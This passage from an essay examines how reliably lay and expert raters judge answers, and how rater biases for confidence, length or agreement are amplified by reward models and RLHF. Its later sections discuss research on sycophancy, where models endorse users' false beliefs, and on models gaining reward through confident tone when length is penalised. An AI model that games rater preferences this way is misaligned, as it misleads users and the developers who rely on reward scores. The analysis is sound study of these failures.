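The academy also suited the study because all professors of introductory calculus used the same syllabus and exams. One professor marked the same exam question for every student, so a lenient professor could not raise only his own students' marks. Students then had to take more advanced courses in mathematics, science and engineering, even if they planned to major in the humanities. Carrell and West could therefore follow students who might otherwise have avoided the subject after having a weak professor.

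For each professor, they estimated how far students' marks differed from what the students' backgrounds and earlier test scores predicted, both in the introductory course and in the later courses. They compared each estimate with the professor's average student evaluations using rank correlations, in which 1 means two rankings match exactly and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Professors with higher evaluations tended to have students who did better in the introductory course (a correlation of 0.36) but worse in later ones (−0.31). The pattern held for all six reported evaluation questions, though the negative link with later results was statistically weaker for three. The calculus professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in evaluations and seventh for student results in his own course.

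Senior professors' students did worse in introductory calculus than lecturers' students, but better in later courses. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced professors may have kept closely to the exam material, which professors saw in advance, while senior professors taught the subject more broadly. They could not observe the classes, so this explanation is a guess.

The differences between professors were small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' marks by about 0.05 standard deviations, in either the introductory course or the later ones. The evidence on evaluations also comes from one subject at one unusual institution. But random assignment makes confounding a less likely explanation for this result than for the links between satisfaction and mortality.

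In the Harvard physics study, a test straight after class contradicted the students' ratings. At the Air Force Academy, an immediate test would have supported the ratings, because the students' favourite professors did raise marks in the current course, but their students did worse in later courses. Likewise, an AI developer who tested users at the end of a conversation might conclude that the users' ratings were sound, even if the answers they liked best left them less able to solve the next problem.

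### Paying doctors and hospitals for satisfaction

Paying people according to the ratings they receive is the closest human parallel to training a model on ratings, because in both cases the ratings can change later behaviour. Since October 2012, patients' ratings of how well doctors communicate have affected how much Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays hospitals, as Singh noted in a letter about Weeks's study. According to Hays, the patient survey made up 30% of a hospital's total performance score in the 2014 fiscal year. Other measures made up the rest, much as AI companies combine user ratings with other signals.

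Some evidence suggests that incentives to satisfy patients affect treatment. Fenton and colleagues cite research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order services that often have little medical benefit, such as advanced scans for acute low back pain. But doctors who accept that kind of contract, or the practices that offer it, might order more scans anyway. Kambam and colleagues cite surveys in which doctors and other providers named fear of a poor rating as one reason for prescribing unnecessary antibiotics.

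Pain treatment caused the most concern. Hospitals in the United States had to ask patients about their pain management in a survey, and some feared that this would push doctors to prescribe opioids unnecessarily. The federal agency that runs Medicare responded by moving away from those questions, according to Healthcare Dive. Its decision shows that officials took the risk seriously, but not that the questions had increased prescribing. Opioid prescriptions had risen over two decades and peaked in 2010, before Medicare tied hospital payments to the survey, so the payments can't have caused that rise.

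Paying doctors more for higher satisfaction scores doesn't necessarily make them better at talking to patients. Jerant and colleagues point out that doctors can also raise their scores by granting requests they should refuse. In most of the studies they cite, differences between patients contributed more to the scores than differences between doctors did, so a doctor could lose money because of which patients they treat.

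Doctors can resist this pressure, however. The doctors in Kambam's study prescribed antibiotics for colds and similar infections at a rate almost 75% below published figures for telemedicine, and still got five stars in 95% of rated visits. Their employer had taught them when antibiotics were appropriate and how to talk to patients who wanted them. Doctors also have professional standards and can recognise a request as harmful even when refusing it may lower their rating.

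Jerant and colleagues recommend keeping the surveys but weakening the financial incentives tied to them. They suggest using the scores to find doctors with consistently low ratings, who may be burned out or need help with communication. Hospitals could then still learn from dissatisfied patients without paying every doctor to raise scores that are already good.

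## Whether experts judge better than lay people

Developers who distrust ordinary raters can hire specialists. A doctor should notice a wrong dose that a patient would miss. But expertise might correct only factual mistakes and leave other errors in place, because knowledgeable people can also like an answer for being long, sounding scientific or reaching a welcome conclusion. Researchers have tested neuroscientists, peer reviewers and doctors, though only some of the experiments included lay people for comparison.

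### Irrelevant neuroscience

People who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. One explanation is that they have trouble imagining the point of view of someone who knows less. Another proposed explanation, that people make more mistakes judging other people's knowledge than their own, only restates the finding.

*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2008 experiment in which Weisberg and colleagues used 18 psychological phenomena. Each phenomenon had a good explanation and a bad one that only restated the result. Some versions also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, though this added nothing to the explanation. Participants rated how satisfying they found each explanation.

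The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, but not the experts'. It made good explanations less satisfying to the experts. The students' result suggests that some training in a subject may not be enough to protect against the effect of irrelevant neuroscience, though only 22 students took part.

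Väth and colleagues ran a similar experiment online with 430 people, ranging from some without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Again, the irrelevant neuroscience appealed mostly to people with less expertise. Based on the coefficients of their statistical model, adding the irrelevant sentence raised ratings about as much as replacing a bad explanation with a good one for people whose highest qualification was a high school diploma. The effect was close to zero for science graduates and negative for people with a doctorate in neuroscience or a related field. These comparisons are rough because the model assumes that each step up in expertise changes the effect by the same amount.

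The experts were not detectably better than other participants at telling good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and some experienced academics rated a restatement 2 or 3. Only 84 participants were at the two highest expertise levels, so the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) describes a larger sample of 580 people with graduate training in science or philosophy. According to Väth and colleagues, experts in that study rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, a gap about three times as wide.

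#### How robust is the effect?

In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) tested a related effect, in which people prefer biological explanations that include irrelevant chemistry. They could not reproduce it in three preregistered experiments, even with some of the original materials. But a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, which Väth and colleagues cite, found a small but clear effect across 60 experiments on neuroscience with about 13,800 participants. The effect was stronger when people could compare the same material with and without the neuroscience, and when they rated satisfaction or understanding instead of giving a jury verdict. Preference labels also usually involve a side-by-side comparison, so the average effect across all the experiments may understate the risk for them.

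Väth's group also tested one of the 18 phenomena on 887 biology and biochemistry undergraduates over 15 years of lectures. The students rated the good explanation higher without neuroscience (0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2) than with it (0.28), and rated the bad explanation about zero either way. Results varied considerably from year to year, and the pattern stabilized only after about 400 ratings. A company that tests a few dozen specialists on a handful of questions could easily draw the wrong conclusion about them.

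### Reviewers who like the result

Scientific journals choose peer reviewers for their expertise and expect them to find mistakes. In 2008 and 2009, researchers randomly assigned 238 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals to receive one of two versions of a fabricated clinical trial report. In one version the trial had a positive result, and in the other it found no difference. The versions were otherwise identical and contained the same deliberate errors. In all, 210 reviewers returned a review.

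| Reviewers' judgment | Positive result | No difference |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average number of deliberate errors found | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Average score for the methods section | 8.24 | 7.53 |

A reviewer might defend the first difference by arguing that surgeons have more use for a treatment that works, although journals that follow this reasoning will give readers a distorted picture of the evidence. The other two differences are harder to defend. Reviewers scored the methods section higher when the result was positive, even though the wording was identical, and they found only half as many errors in that version.

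The trial shows that experts' ability to find errors can depend on whether they like the conclusion, even when they have the knowledge to check for them. Perhaps the reviewers read a disappointing paper more suspiciously and a pleasing one more quickly. A doctor who compares two AI answers might likewise be less careful in checking the one she agrees with. The trial had no lay group, but lay readers would probably have found fewer errors in either version.

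### Reviews padded to nearly three times their length

In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested whether experts reward length. They made longer versions of ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, without adding anything useful. For example, they repeated the summary in other parts of the review, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions. The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

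They then randomly assigned 458 people to rate either the short or the long version of one review. These people had reviewed other papers for the conference or overseen reviews of them. The long versions averaged 4.29 on a seven-point scale and the short ones 3.73. If one person rated the short version and another rated the long one, the long version would get the higher score about 64% of the time, counting ties as half.

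The raters also scored the reviews on four specific criteria, using five-point scales. Padding had the largest effect on the score for covering all the required aspects, raising it by 0.83 points. Someone skimming a long review could easily assume that it covered more. But padding also raised scores for how well the review supported its claims (by 0.31) and how well the reviewer understood the paper (by 0.25), so a developer can't count on specific criteria to remove the bias.

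Senior raters, who had overseen other people's reviews, favoured the long versions by 0.39 points, compared with 0.58 for ordinary reviewers. With only 124 senior raters, this difference could be due to chance. The raters were volunteers who knew their ratings had no consequences, so they may have read less carefully than they would for a real decision. But paid annotators work under time pressure and may not read any more carefully.

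#### Authors rating reviews of their own work

Goldberg and colleagues also asked authors to rate reviews of their own papers. Authors know their papers better than anyone, but they also want favorable reviews. The researchers compared 418 pairs of reviews. In each pair, one review recommended accepting a paper and the other recommended rejecting it. The same author had rated both reviews, they were similar in length, and people who had not written the paper had given them similar scores.

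Authors rated favourable reviews 1.41 points higher on average, about two and a half times the effect of padding. The other three groups of evaluators, who had not written the papers, did not strongly prefer favourable reviews. Authors did not receive favourable or hostile reviews at random, so some may have noticed real misunderstandings in the hostile ones that outsiders overlooked. That would explain part of the gap, but 1.41 points is a lot on a seven-point scale when outsiders thought the reviews were about equally good.

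The same could happen with specialists who rate AI answers about their own research, or about a treatment they prescribe every day. They would be the best informed raters available, but they might also be the most pleased by a flattering answer.

### Do doctors know when they are right?

A rater judging an answer such as "the cause is unclear" has to decide whether the case really is unclear. A doctor who wrongly thinks the diagnosis is obvious may mark down an honest answer for being vague. Studies of doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses therefore give some idea of how well they would judge an AI model's uncertainty.

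In *Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?* (2005), Friedman, Gatti and colleagues gave difficult cases to 72 medical students, 72 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 72 experienced faculty internists. Each person read nine cases from a set of 36, listed possible diagnoses and said how likely they were to seek help. The researchers took a low likelihood of seeking help as a sign of confidence and counted a list as correct if it included the true diagnosis.

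The middle column below comes from *You think the diagnosis is correct* in Today's Hospitalist. The last column combines those numbers with the paper's figures on how often each group's misjudgments were due to overconfidence.

| Group | Confidence matched correctness | Confident but wrong, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 78% | About 6% |
| Residents | 63% | About 15% |
| Faculty | 64% | About 13% |

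Friedman told Today's Hospitalist that the students did best only because the cases were far too hard for them and they knew it. Experienced doctors had a harder judgment to make because they were right more often and had to work out when. They were also more often underconfident than overconfident. Some of that apparent underconfidence may have been caution, since a doctor can be fairly sure of a diagnosis and still want a second opinion.

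A later experiment gave 118 American general internists two easier cases and two harder ones, and asked them directly how confident they were in their diagnoses. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right but only 5.8% of the harder ones, yet their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. More confident doctors also asked for fewer additional tests, so those who most needed to check their diagnosis may have been less likely to do so. Similarly, in the advice experiments, people with a confident adviser were less likely to pay for feedback.

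Experience can improve calibration, though. Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, showed about 70 people photographs of skin conditions. For each photograph, participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 33% (a pure guess) to 100%. Medical students' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for dermatology residents and 6.3 for qualified dermatologists. The dermatologists also tended to be more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, which was barely true of the students. But the study included only 14 students and 24 dermatologists, and doctors don't usually diagnose from a photograph without a patient history.

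Doctors aren't always overconfident on average. *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* reports a survey in which anaesthesiology residents answered 80.9% of the questions correctly but were confident in only 64.2% of their answers. When they were confident, they were right 90.8% of the time, but half of them gave at least one confident wrong answer. This group would judge most answers about brain death well, but a developer who relied on one resident per label would still collect some confident mistakes.

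None of these experiments asked doctors to rate somebody else's uncertainty. An answer that lists other possible diagnoses might remind an overconfident doctor of one she had missed, in which case she would judge the answer better than she diagnosed the case. Doctors also have no agreed definition of uncertainty. Bhise, Rajan and colleagues (2017), in *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine*, reviewed 123 articles on the subject and found that none defined it. They proposed defining it as a doctor's subjective perception of being unable to explain the patient's problem accurately. By that definition, the same case can be uncertain for one doctor and clear to another, so an AI answer that calls it unclear will please only the first doctor.

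### Doctors and lay people on the same AI answers

A few recent studies have asked both professionals and lay people to rate AI answers about health. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten lay people rated how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answered the kind of questions patients ask. The lay people rated all three models favourably and barely distinguished between them.

The doctors flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of the answers from any model, so the lay people may have been right to trust those answers. To find out whether lay people would also trust bad advice, researchers would have to show them answers with known errors.

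ChatGPT answers that doctors considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. With Gemini, lay people put more trust in the answers that doctors considered more accurate. Ten lay raters, with an average age of about 25, are too few to settle which pattern is typical. The ChatGPT pattern fits the experiments on ease of reading, and it suggests that training a model only on what lay users find clear could make it somewhat less accurate.

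Doctors may also overlook problems that patients notice. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), patients gave doctors' written answers average scores of 2.5 for trust, 2.1 for how easy they were to understand and 2.3 for emotional tone. The experts' scores for the same answers were exactly 5.00 for accuracy, style and precision, with no variation. Every expert is unlikely to have found every answer perfect, so the researchers may have set the doctors' answers as the benchmark. If so, the experts' scores can't measure disagreement between the groups. The patients' scores still matter, because patients may get little from an accurate answer that they don't understand or trust.

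Professionals don't necessarily favour other professionals' answers. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), general users and therapists compared answers from AI models with answers from licensed therapists. Overall, participants rated the AI answers higher on every quality, and those who correctly recognised which answers came from AI still preferred them. Even so, users may remain reluctant to rely on AI for their mental health. The study measured what people thought of the answers, not whether they helped anyone, so we can't tell from it whether the AI gave better support or just wrote in a more supportive style.

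### How often doctors agree with one another

If experts judged only the facts, they should mostly agree. The largest body of evidence on this comes from HealthBench, a test in which doctors decided whether AI answers to health questions met written criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 doctors. In most cases, two doctors judged the same answer on the same criterion. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

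That figure looks better than it is because doctors said the criterion was met 77% of the time. Two doctors who each gave that verdict at random 77% of the time would disagree in about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The real doctors disagreed only a little over a third less often than that. The comparison is rough, since some cases had more than two doctors and some criteria were easier to meet than others.

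Differences in strictness between doctors accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusual doctors, the disagreement rate barely changed. A company would therefore gain little from looking for a few bad graders.

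Matching doctors to cases in their own specialty made no detectable difference either. This was a weak test, because the data did not include the doctors' specialties and the researchers inferred them from the cases each doctor judged. Doctors mostly agreed on answers that were clearly good or clearly bad and split over borderline ones. Some of this pattern arises because the researchers used the doctors' own verdicts to measure quality, but it remained when they left out the case in question.

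The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high for questions that lacked context or were ambiguously worded as for questions with no uncertainty, but they were no higher when the medical evidence itself was unclear. Among the groups of criteria, those about hedging had the least disagreement (19.2%) and those about asking the user for more context had the most (30.0%).

This suggests that doctors can often agree on whether an answer expresses the right amount of doubt if they have written criteria and enough information about the case. They might do worse if they simply chose the answer they preferred. Some may also have agreed because they were overconfident in the same way.

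Borgohain and Mariathas point out that doctors disagree in ordinary medical work too. Pathologists examining breast biopsies agreed 75.3% of the time, and only 48% of the time on borderline cases of abnormal cells. An AI company can't expect its medical raters to agree much more often on difficult questions.

### Which errors expertise corrects

Knowledge should help specialists most with facts they can check in their own field. The dermatologists, for example, identified more of the skin conditions than the students did and had a better sense of when they were right. The orthopaedic reviewers are a partial exception. They were presumably much better than lay people at finding errors, but they used that ability less when the result was positive.

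The advantage may also disappear quickly outside the specialist's field. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* reports that clinicians did badly on questions about statistics and were confident in both their right and wrong answers. The questions covered subjects that patients might well ask a doctor or a chatbot about, such as how to interpret a vaccine's efficacy. A developer who hires doctors to rate medical answers would therefore have more reason to trust their ratings on symptoms than on the meaning of a trial result.

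For some questions, nobody has the relevant knowledge. *Uncertainty in experts’ judgments exposes the vulnerability of research reporting anecdotes* found experts no better than lay people at explaining anecdotes about clever animals. A story about a dog that seems to understand a problem fits many explanations, and even an expert who has studied dogs for years can't tell which one is right. Raters face similar questions when a user describes a friend's odd behaviour and asks what the friend was thinking.

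The evidence is divided on whether expertise helps raters resist superficial features. Neuroscientists resisted irrelevant neuroscience better than lay people did, probably because they knew that a mention of the frontal lobe explained nothing. But machine learning researchers gave higher scores to padded reviews, even though a close reading would have revealed the repetition. This may be because experts could recognise the neuroscience claim as empty, while the padding contained nothing false or irrelevant for them to object to. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* found that length and irrelevant neuroscience independently made explanations more satisfying, so a rater could learn to resist one and still reward the other.

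Expertise seems to protect raters least when they welcome the conclusion. NeurIPS authors knew their subject and still gave much higher ratings to reviewers who liked their work. Their stake in the result probably explains this, and an outside expert would not have had that stake.

Tone is the hardest to assess, because none of these experiments gave experts the same facts in both a confident and a hesitant version. In the headache example, a neurologist would know that a fever with a stiff neck can be an emergency, and would probably mark down answer A for leaving that out. If both answers included the warning but one still called the cause "certainly tension", she would have to rely on her own sense of how certain the diagnosis was.

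## Theory: how a systematic rater error enters a trained model

Experts and lay people may both slightly favour an answer that says "certainly". The effect on a model depends on how training uses their votes. We can use simple mathematics to trace how such a bias would pass from the votes to the trained model, but not to show that raters have it.

### The standard model of a choice

Developers can see which answer a rater picks, but they can't see how good she thinks each one is. Every method that learns from preference labels therefore has to assume some model of how people choose, as Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the usual one:

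P(rater picks answer 1 over answer 2) = logistic(β(r1 − r2))

Here r1 and r2 are the true quality of the two answers, and β is how consistently the rater's choices follow quality. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number x into a probability. It gives 50% when x is 0, 73% when x is 1 and 95% when x is 3. So if β = 1 and one answer is better by one unit, the rater picks it 73% of the time. A rater with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the better answer.

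Training a reward model runs this formula backwards, from the votes to the scores, usually on the assumption that β is 1.

As Horter and colleagues note, a fixed β treats every departure from quality as random noise. To represent a systematic error, we can add a bonus b to the answer that sounds confident:

P(rater picks the confident answer) = logistic(β(r_confident + b − r_other))

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) use a model of this kind in *BA-DPO*, with a separate bonus for each rater.

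### The headache answers again

Suppose answer A, which says "certainly tension", is worse than answer B by 0.5. The table shows how three groups of raters would compare the two answers and what a reward model would learn from their ratings.

| Raters | β | b | Votes for A | Learned quality of A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 1 | 0 | 38% | −0.5 |
| Careless | 0.5 | 0 | 44% | −0.25 |
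| Biased towards confidence | 1 | 1 | 62% | +0.5 |

The careless raters make the two answers look more alike than they are, but raters overall still choose B more often. With 100 labels, A would get the majority by chance about one time in ten. With 1,000, this would happen less than once in 10,000 tries.

The biased raters reverse the ranking. With 100 of their labels, the learned difference would usually fall between 0.1 and 0.9. With 10,000 it would fall between 0.46 and 0.54, so the extra labels make the estimate more precise but don't correct the bias.

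A bonus of 1 is large but not absurd, since it would give the confident answer 73% of the votes if both answers were equally good. Students in Price and Stone's study preferred the overconfident of two equally accurate advisers by two to one, which corresponds to a bonus of about 0.7.

The bonus can also be negative. More than 80% of Gaertig and Simmons's participants chose approximate odds over flat predictions, which gives flat certainty a bonus below −1.4. Training on such choices would push a model towards quoting odds, even when it had no good grounds for them.

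### How training amplifies the bonus

If 62% of raters prefer answer A, the trained model may give A much more than 62% of the time, because training pushes the model toward answers that score highly.

If training finds the best compromise between a high score and the penalty for moving away from the starting model, a simple rule gives the result, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. For two answers, it comes to this:

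odds of A after training = odds of A before training × e^(k × learned difference)

The number k is the strength of the training, and it is high when the penalty is weak. The next table shows how often the model gives A after training if it starts by giving A and B equally often.

| Strength k | Unbiased raters | Careless raters | Biased raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 44% | 62% |
| 5 | 8% | 22% | 92% |
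| 10 | Under 1% | 8% | 99% |

Strong training nearly eliminates the answer that raters rank lower. This is useful when the ranking is right, but harmful when bias reverses the ranking, because the lower-ranked answer is then the better one. In that case, as k rises, the model's average score goes up while the average true quality of its answers goes down by the same amount, so a developer who watched only the score would think the model was steadily improving.

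*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme case, in which 51% of raters prefer one answer and the trained model gives it every time. This happens when training maximizes the reward model's score with no penalty for departing from the original model. Training with this penalty, as is usual, can also exaggerate majorities, even when the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences perfectly.

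A confident tone is also easy to add. A model needs facts about headaches to write a better answer about them, and those facts won't help with a question about tax, but it can write "certainly" in both answers. So even a bonus for confidence that is too small to decide many votes can raise the model's reward on every question.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents systematic rater error by splitting the reward into a true part and a spurious part. Suppose 70% of an answer's score depends on whether it is acceptable and 30% on whether it sounds confident. An answer that has an 80% chance of being acceptable but doesn't sound confident at all scores 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. One that has a 50% chance and sounds fully confident scores 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. Training therefore favours the second answer, which is less likely to be acceptable, even though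 most of the reward depends on acceptability.

A tone that a model rarely uses can become common in the answers users see if the reward model scores it highly. Some developers have a model write several answers and return the one with the highest score. Suppose one in ten of the model's answers says "certainly", and the reward model scores those highest. If the model writes 16 answers each time, users will see a "certainly" answer 81% of the time.

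#### Evidence that amplification happens

Ferrara and colleagues introduced a rater bias of known size. They ended each answer in a training set with a signature, and simulated 60 raters who gave answers signed with a woman's name an average bonus of about 1. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the labels without a separate reward model. The model signed with women's names half the time before training and about 96% of the time afterwards. Because the simulated raters followed the formula exactly, the experiment tests the training step but provides little evidence about how people rate.

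Results with real raters were less uniform. In a public set of labels, raters preferred longer answers and answers with formatting, such as headings or bold type, by almost the same margin. If none of the preference was deserved, that margin is equivalent to a bonus of about 1. Training a small model on these labels with DPO made its answers about a third longer but barely changed how often it used formatting. We therefore can't use the strength of a preference in the labels to predict how far training will amplify it.

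In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score well with a reward model, and in some runs they subtracted points for length. Without the length penalty, the model's expressed confidence did not change, so training on a reward model need not make answers more confident. With the penalty, its answers became shorter but more confident, and it got fewer open-ended factual questions right. This suggests that a model that can no longer gain points through length may gain them through confidence instead.

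### When agreement scores better than correction

Shapira and colleagues worked out more exactly when training increases a behaviour. They studied sycophancy, specifically agreement with a user's false belief, but the first part of their analysis applies to any behaviour measurable in an answer, including a confident tone.

Theoretical work shows that training makes a behaviour more common if it is overrepresented among the answers that score highly. When training is weak, the effect depends on average scores, so the model will agree more often if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. When training is strong, the highest scores matter most, and a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can make the model more sycophantic even if correcting answers score higher on average.

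The starting model matters too. If it almost never endorses a particular mistake, training has little to amplify.

The researchers then traced the difference in scores back to the raters. The reward model favours agreement on average if the log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer are positive on average. The logistic function converts log-odds into a probability, so log-odds of 0 mean an even split, about 0.2 means 55% and about −2.9 means 5%. Suppose raters compare ten pairs of answers to the same question. The agreeing answer wins nine of them with 55% of the votes and loses the tenth with 5%. The average log-odds are about −0.1, so the reward model will slightly favour correction even though agreement won most of the comparisons.

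For the headache answers, this means raters could often mildly prefer false certainty without passing that preference on to the model, provided they emphatically rejected the worst cases. This exact link between votes and scores depends on the raters' choices fitting the standard formula. If they fit it only roughly, the tilt in the votes must be larger than the error in the fit before its effect is certain.

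Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement with the mistake, and the effect grew with the number of answers, but on the other questions it reduced agreement.

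These results support the predicted direction of the change, although the reward models usually favoured true answers over false ones. The results don't show that human raters caused the models to favour false answers in the remaining cases. The researchers also instructed the model to agree or disagree, so its answers may differ from those it would write without that instruction.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who asks a question also rates the answers, as chatbot users do. Someone who holds a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that repeats it, while an independent rater may not share the belief.

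### Votes alone can't separate quality from error

The examples so far assume we know that A is the worse answer. If a developer knows only that A won 62% of the votes, several explanations fit that result equally well.

| True quality of A minus B | Bonus for confidence | Predicted votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 62% |
| 1.5 | −1 | 62% |

The raters may be overvaluing confidence, undervaluing it or judging correctly. Collecting more votes would not help determine which, because all three explanations predict the same votes.

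Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a more general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a "planner", which turns those values into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any set of values, because there is always a possible planner that produces that behaviour no matter what the person values. Even someone who knew exactly what a person would do in every situation could not work out from this alone what the person wanted.

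Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, fails to separate what people value from the mistakes they make. One very simple explanation is that people value exactly what they do and never make mistakes. Another is that people want the opposite of what we suppose and are consistently bad at getting it. This is about as simple as the sensible explanation because it only adds two minus signs, one to what people want and one to how they pursue it. In the headache case, the simplest explanation is that raters have no bonus, and a developer who accepted it would trust the biased votes.

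Their argument is weaker where they claim that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complicated than the absurd ones. They present this as a conjecture and support it with informal points, such as how many biases people have and how long scholars have failed to find a simple theory of them. The problem with the headache votes doesn't depend on this conjecture.

Ferrara and colleagues proved a closely related result for preference labels. If enough raters judge some of the same pairs, their votes are enough to estimate how much each rater's bonus differs from the others', but not the average bonus. For example, if the votes show that one rater's bonus is 0.8 higher than another's, the two bonuses could be 1 and 0.2, or 0.4 and −0.4. A developer can therefore find the raters who are unusually fond of confidence, but can't tell from the votes whether the typical rater is too fond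 of it.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons also leave the zero point and scale of the scores undetermined, and that developers can fix both by asking raters whether each answer meets two set standards. But these questions may not remove a systematic error, because a rater who favors confident answers in comparisons may well favor them just as much when she judges each answer on its own.

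### Assumptions and checkable cases

We may still be able to learn what people value. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree when they judge each other's preferences and mistakes. People must therefore share assumptions that they didn't get from behaviour alone, and a fairly small set of such assumptions might be enough to infer those values from behaviour.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They assumed that a person has the same biases across similar tasks. They also added either a second assumption, that the person's choices are close to the best ones, or some tasks where the person's goals were known.

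The "people" were simulated agents that moved around a grid with built-in biases such as overconfidence or short-sightedness. Learning an agent's bias sometimes gave a better estimate of its goals than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network used to learn the bias was inaccurate, and its errors outweighed the benefit of learning. The experiment shows a possible way around the impossibility result, but not yet a practical one.

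Assuming that people choose fairly well rules out absurd explanations of preference labels, such as raters wanting bad answers. It helps much less in telling a bonus of 0 from a bonus of 1, because raters with either bonus choose fairly well. Cases with known answers are more useful for telling the two bonuses apart.

Suppose a developer collects 100 pairs of answers in which one answer sounds more certain than the evidence allows. Experts have confirmed that the answers in each pair are otherwise equally good. If raters choose the more certain answer in 73 of the pairs, the bonus for sounding certain is about 1. The developer can subtract this bonus from the learned difference of 0.5 between the headache answers to get the correct figure, −0.5.

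With only 100 such pairs, the estimated bonus could easily be off by 0.4 in either direction, so the corrected difference would be between about −0.9 and −0.1. A million more ordinary votes would not narrow this range. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit when a small trusted set of labels is used to remove all the bias from a large cheap set. Unless the signals from the two kinds of label match almost perfectly, the size of the trusted set limits the precision of the result. They therefore leave in some bias when the noise added by removing it would outweigh the benefit. Their cheap labels came from AI models, but the same trade-off applies to human ones.

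The correction also assumes that raters have the same bias in cases that can be checked and cases that can't. Shah and colleagues call their version of this a strong assumption, since people may have different biases in different tasks. Raters might resist false certainty about a date they can look up but be persuaded by it in a diagnosis they can't check.

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility for teaching an algorithm to tell biases from preferences. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples of biases are enough, because they let the algorithm make sense of everything else people have written about biases and preferences. In the pessimistic one, some biases resemble preferences so closely that a few examples don't help. Armstrong's example is anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects how much someone will pay for something.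 He considers this formally very close to having a taste for one thing over another.

### Bonuses that vary and bonuses that are deserved

Giving every rater the same bonus is a simplification. In the experiments on advice, some people took confidence as a sign of expertise and others took it as a sign of incompetence. Suppose half the raters give answer A a bonus of 1 and the other half give it a bonus of −1. A then gets about 40% of the votes, and the reward model learns a difference of −0.4, close to the true −0.5. The biases mostly cancel out and do little more harm than carelessness. Ferrara and colleagues saw partial cancellation when they gave one group of simulated raters the opposite bias from the rest.

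The same 40% could also come from raters who are all alike. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that researchers can't identify hidden types of rater from choices between two answers, and need rankings of at least three. Developers can also estimate how raters differ if they record who cast each vote.

The bonus may also change from hour to hour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk model each label as depending on the rater's state at the time, so the reward model learns an average over rested and exhausted raters. Some preferences are circular and don't fit any set of scores, for example when raters prefer a kind answer to a precise one, the precise one to a short one, and the short one to the kind one.

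The problem is harder when raters are partly right to give the bonus. Suppose a warm answer is 0.5 points worse than a blunt one on accuracy, and raters give it a bonus of 1 point for warmth. If its comfort is worth 0.8 points to the user, the warm answer is better overall by 0.3 points, and only 0.2 points of the bonus are an error. Subtracting the full bonus would train a colder model than users need, while subtracting nothing would slightly overvalue warmth but still rank the answers correctly.

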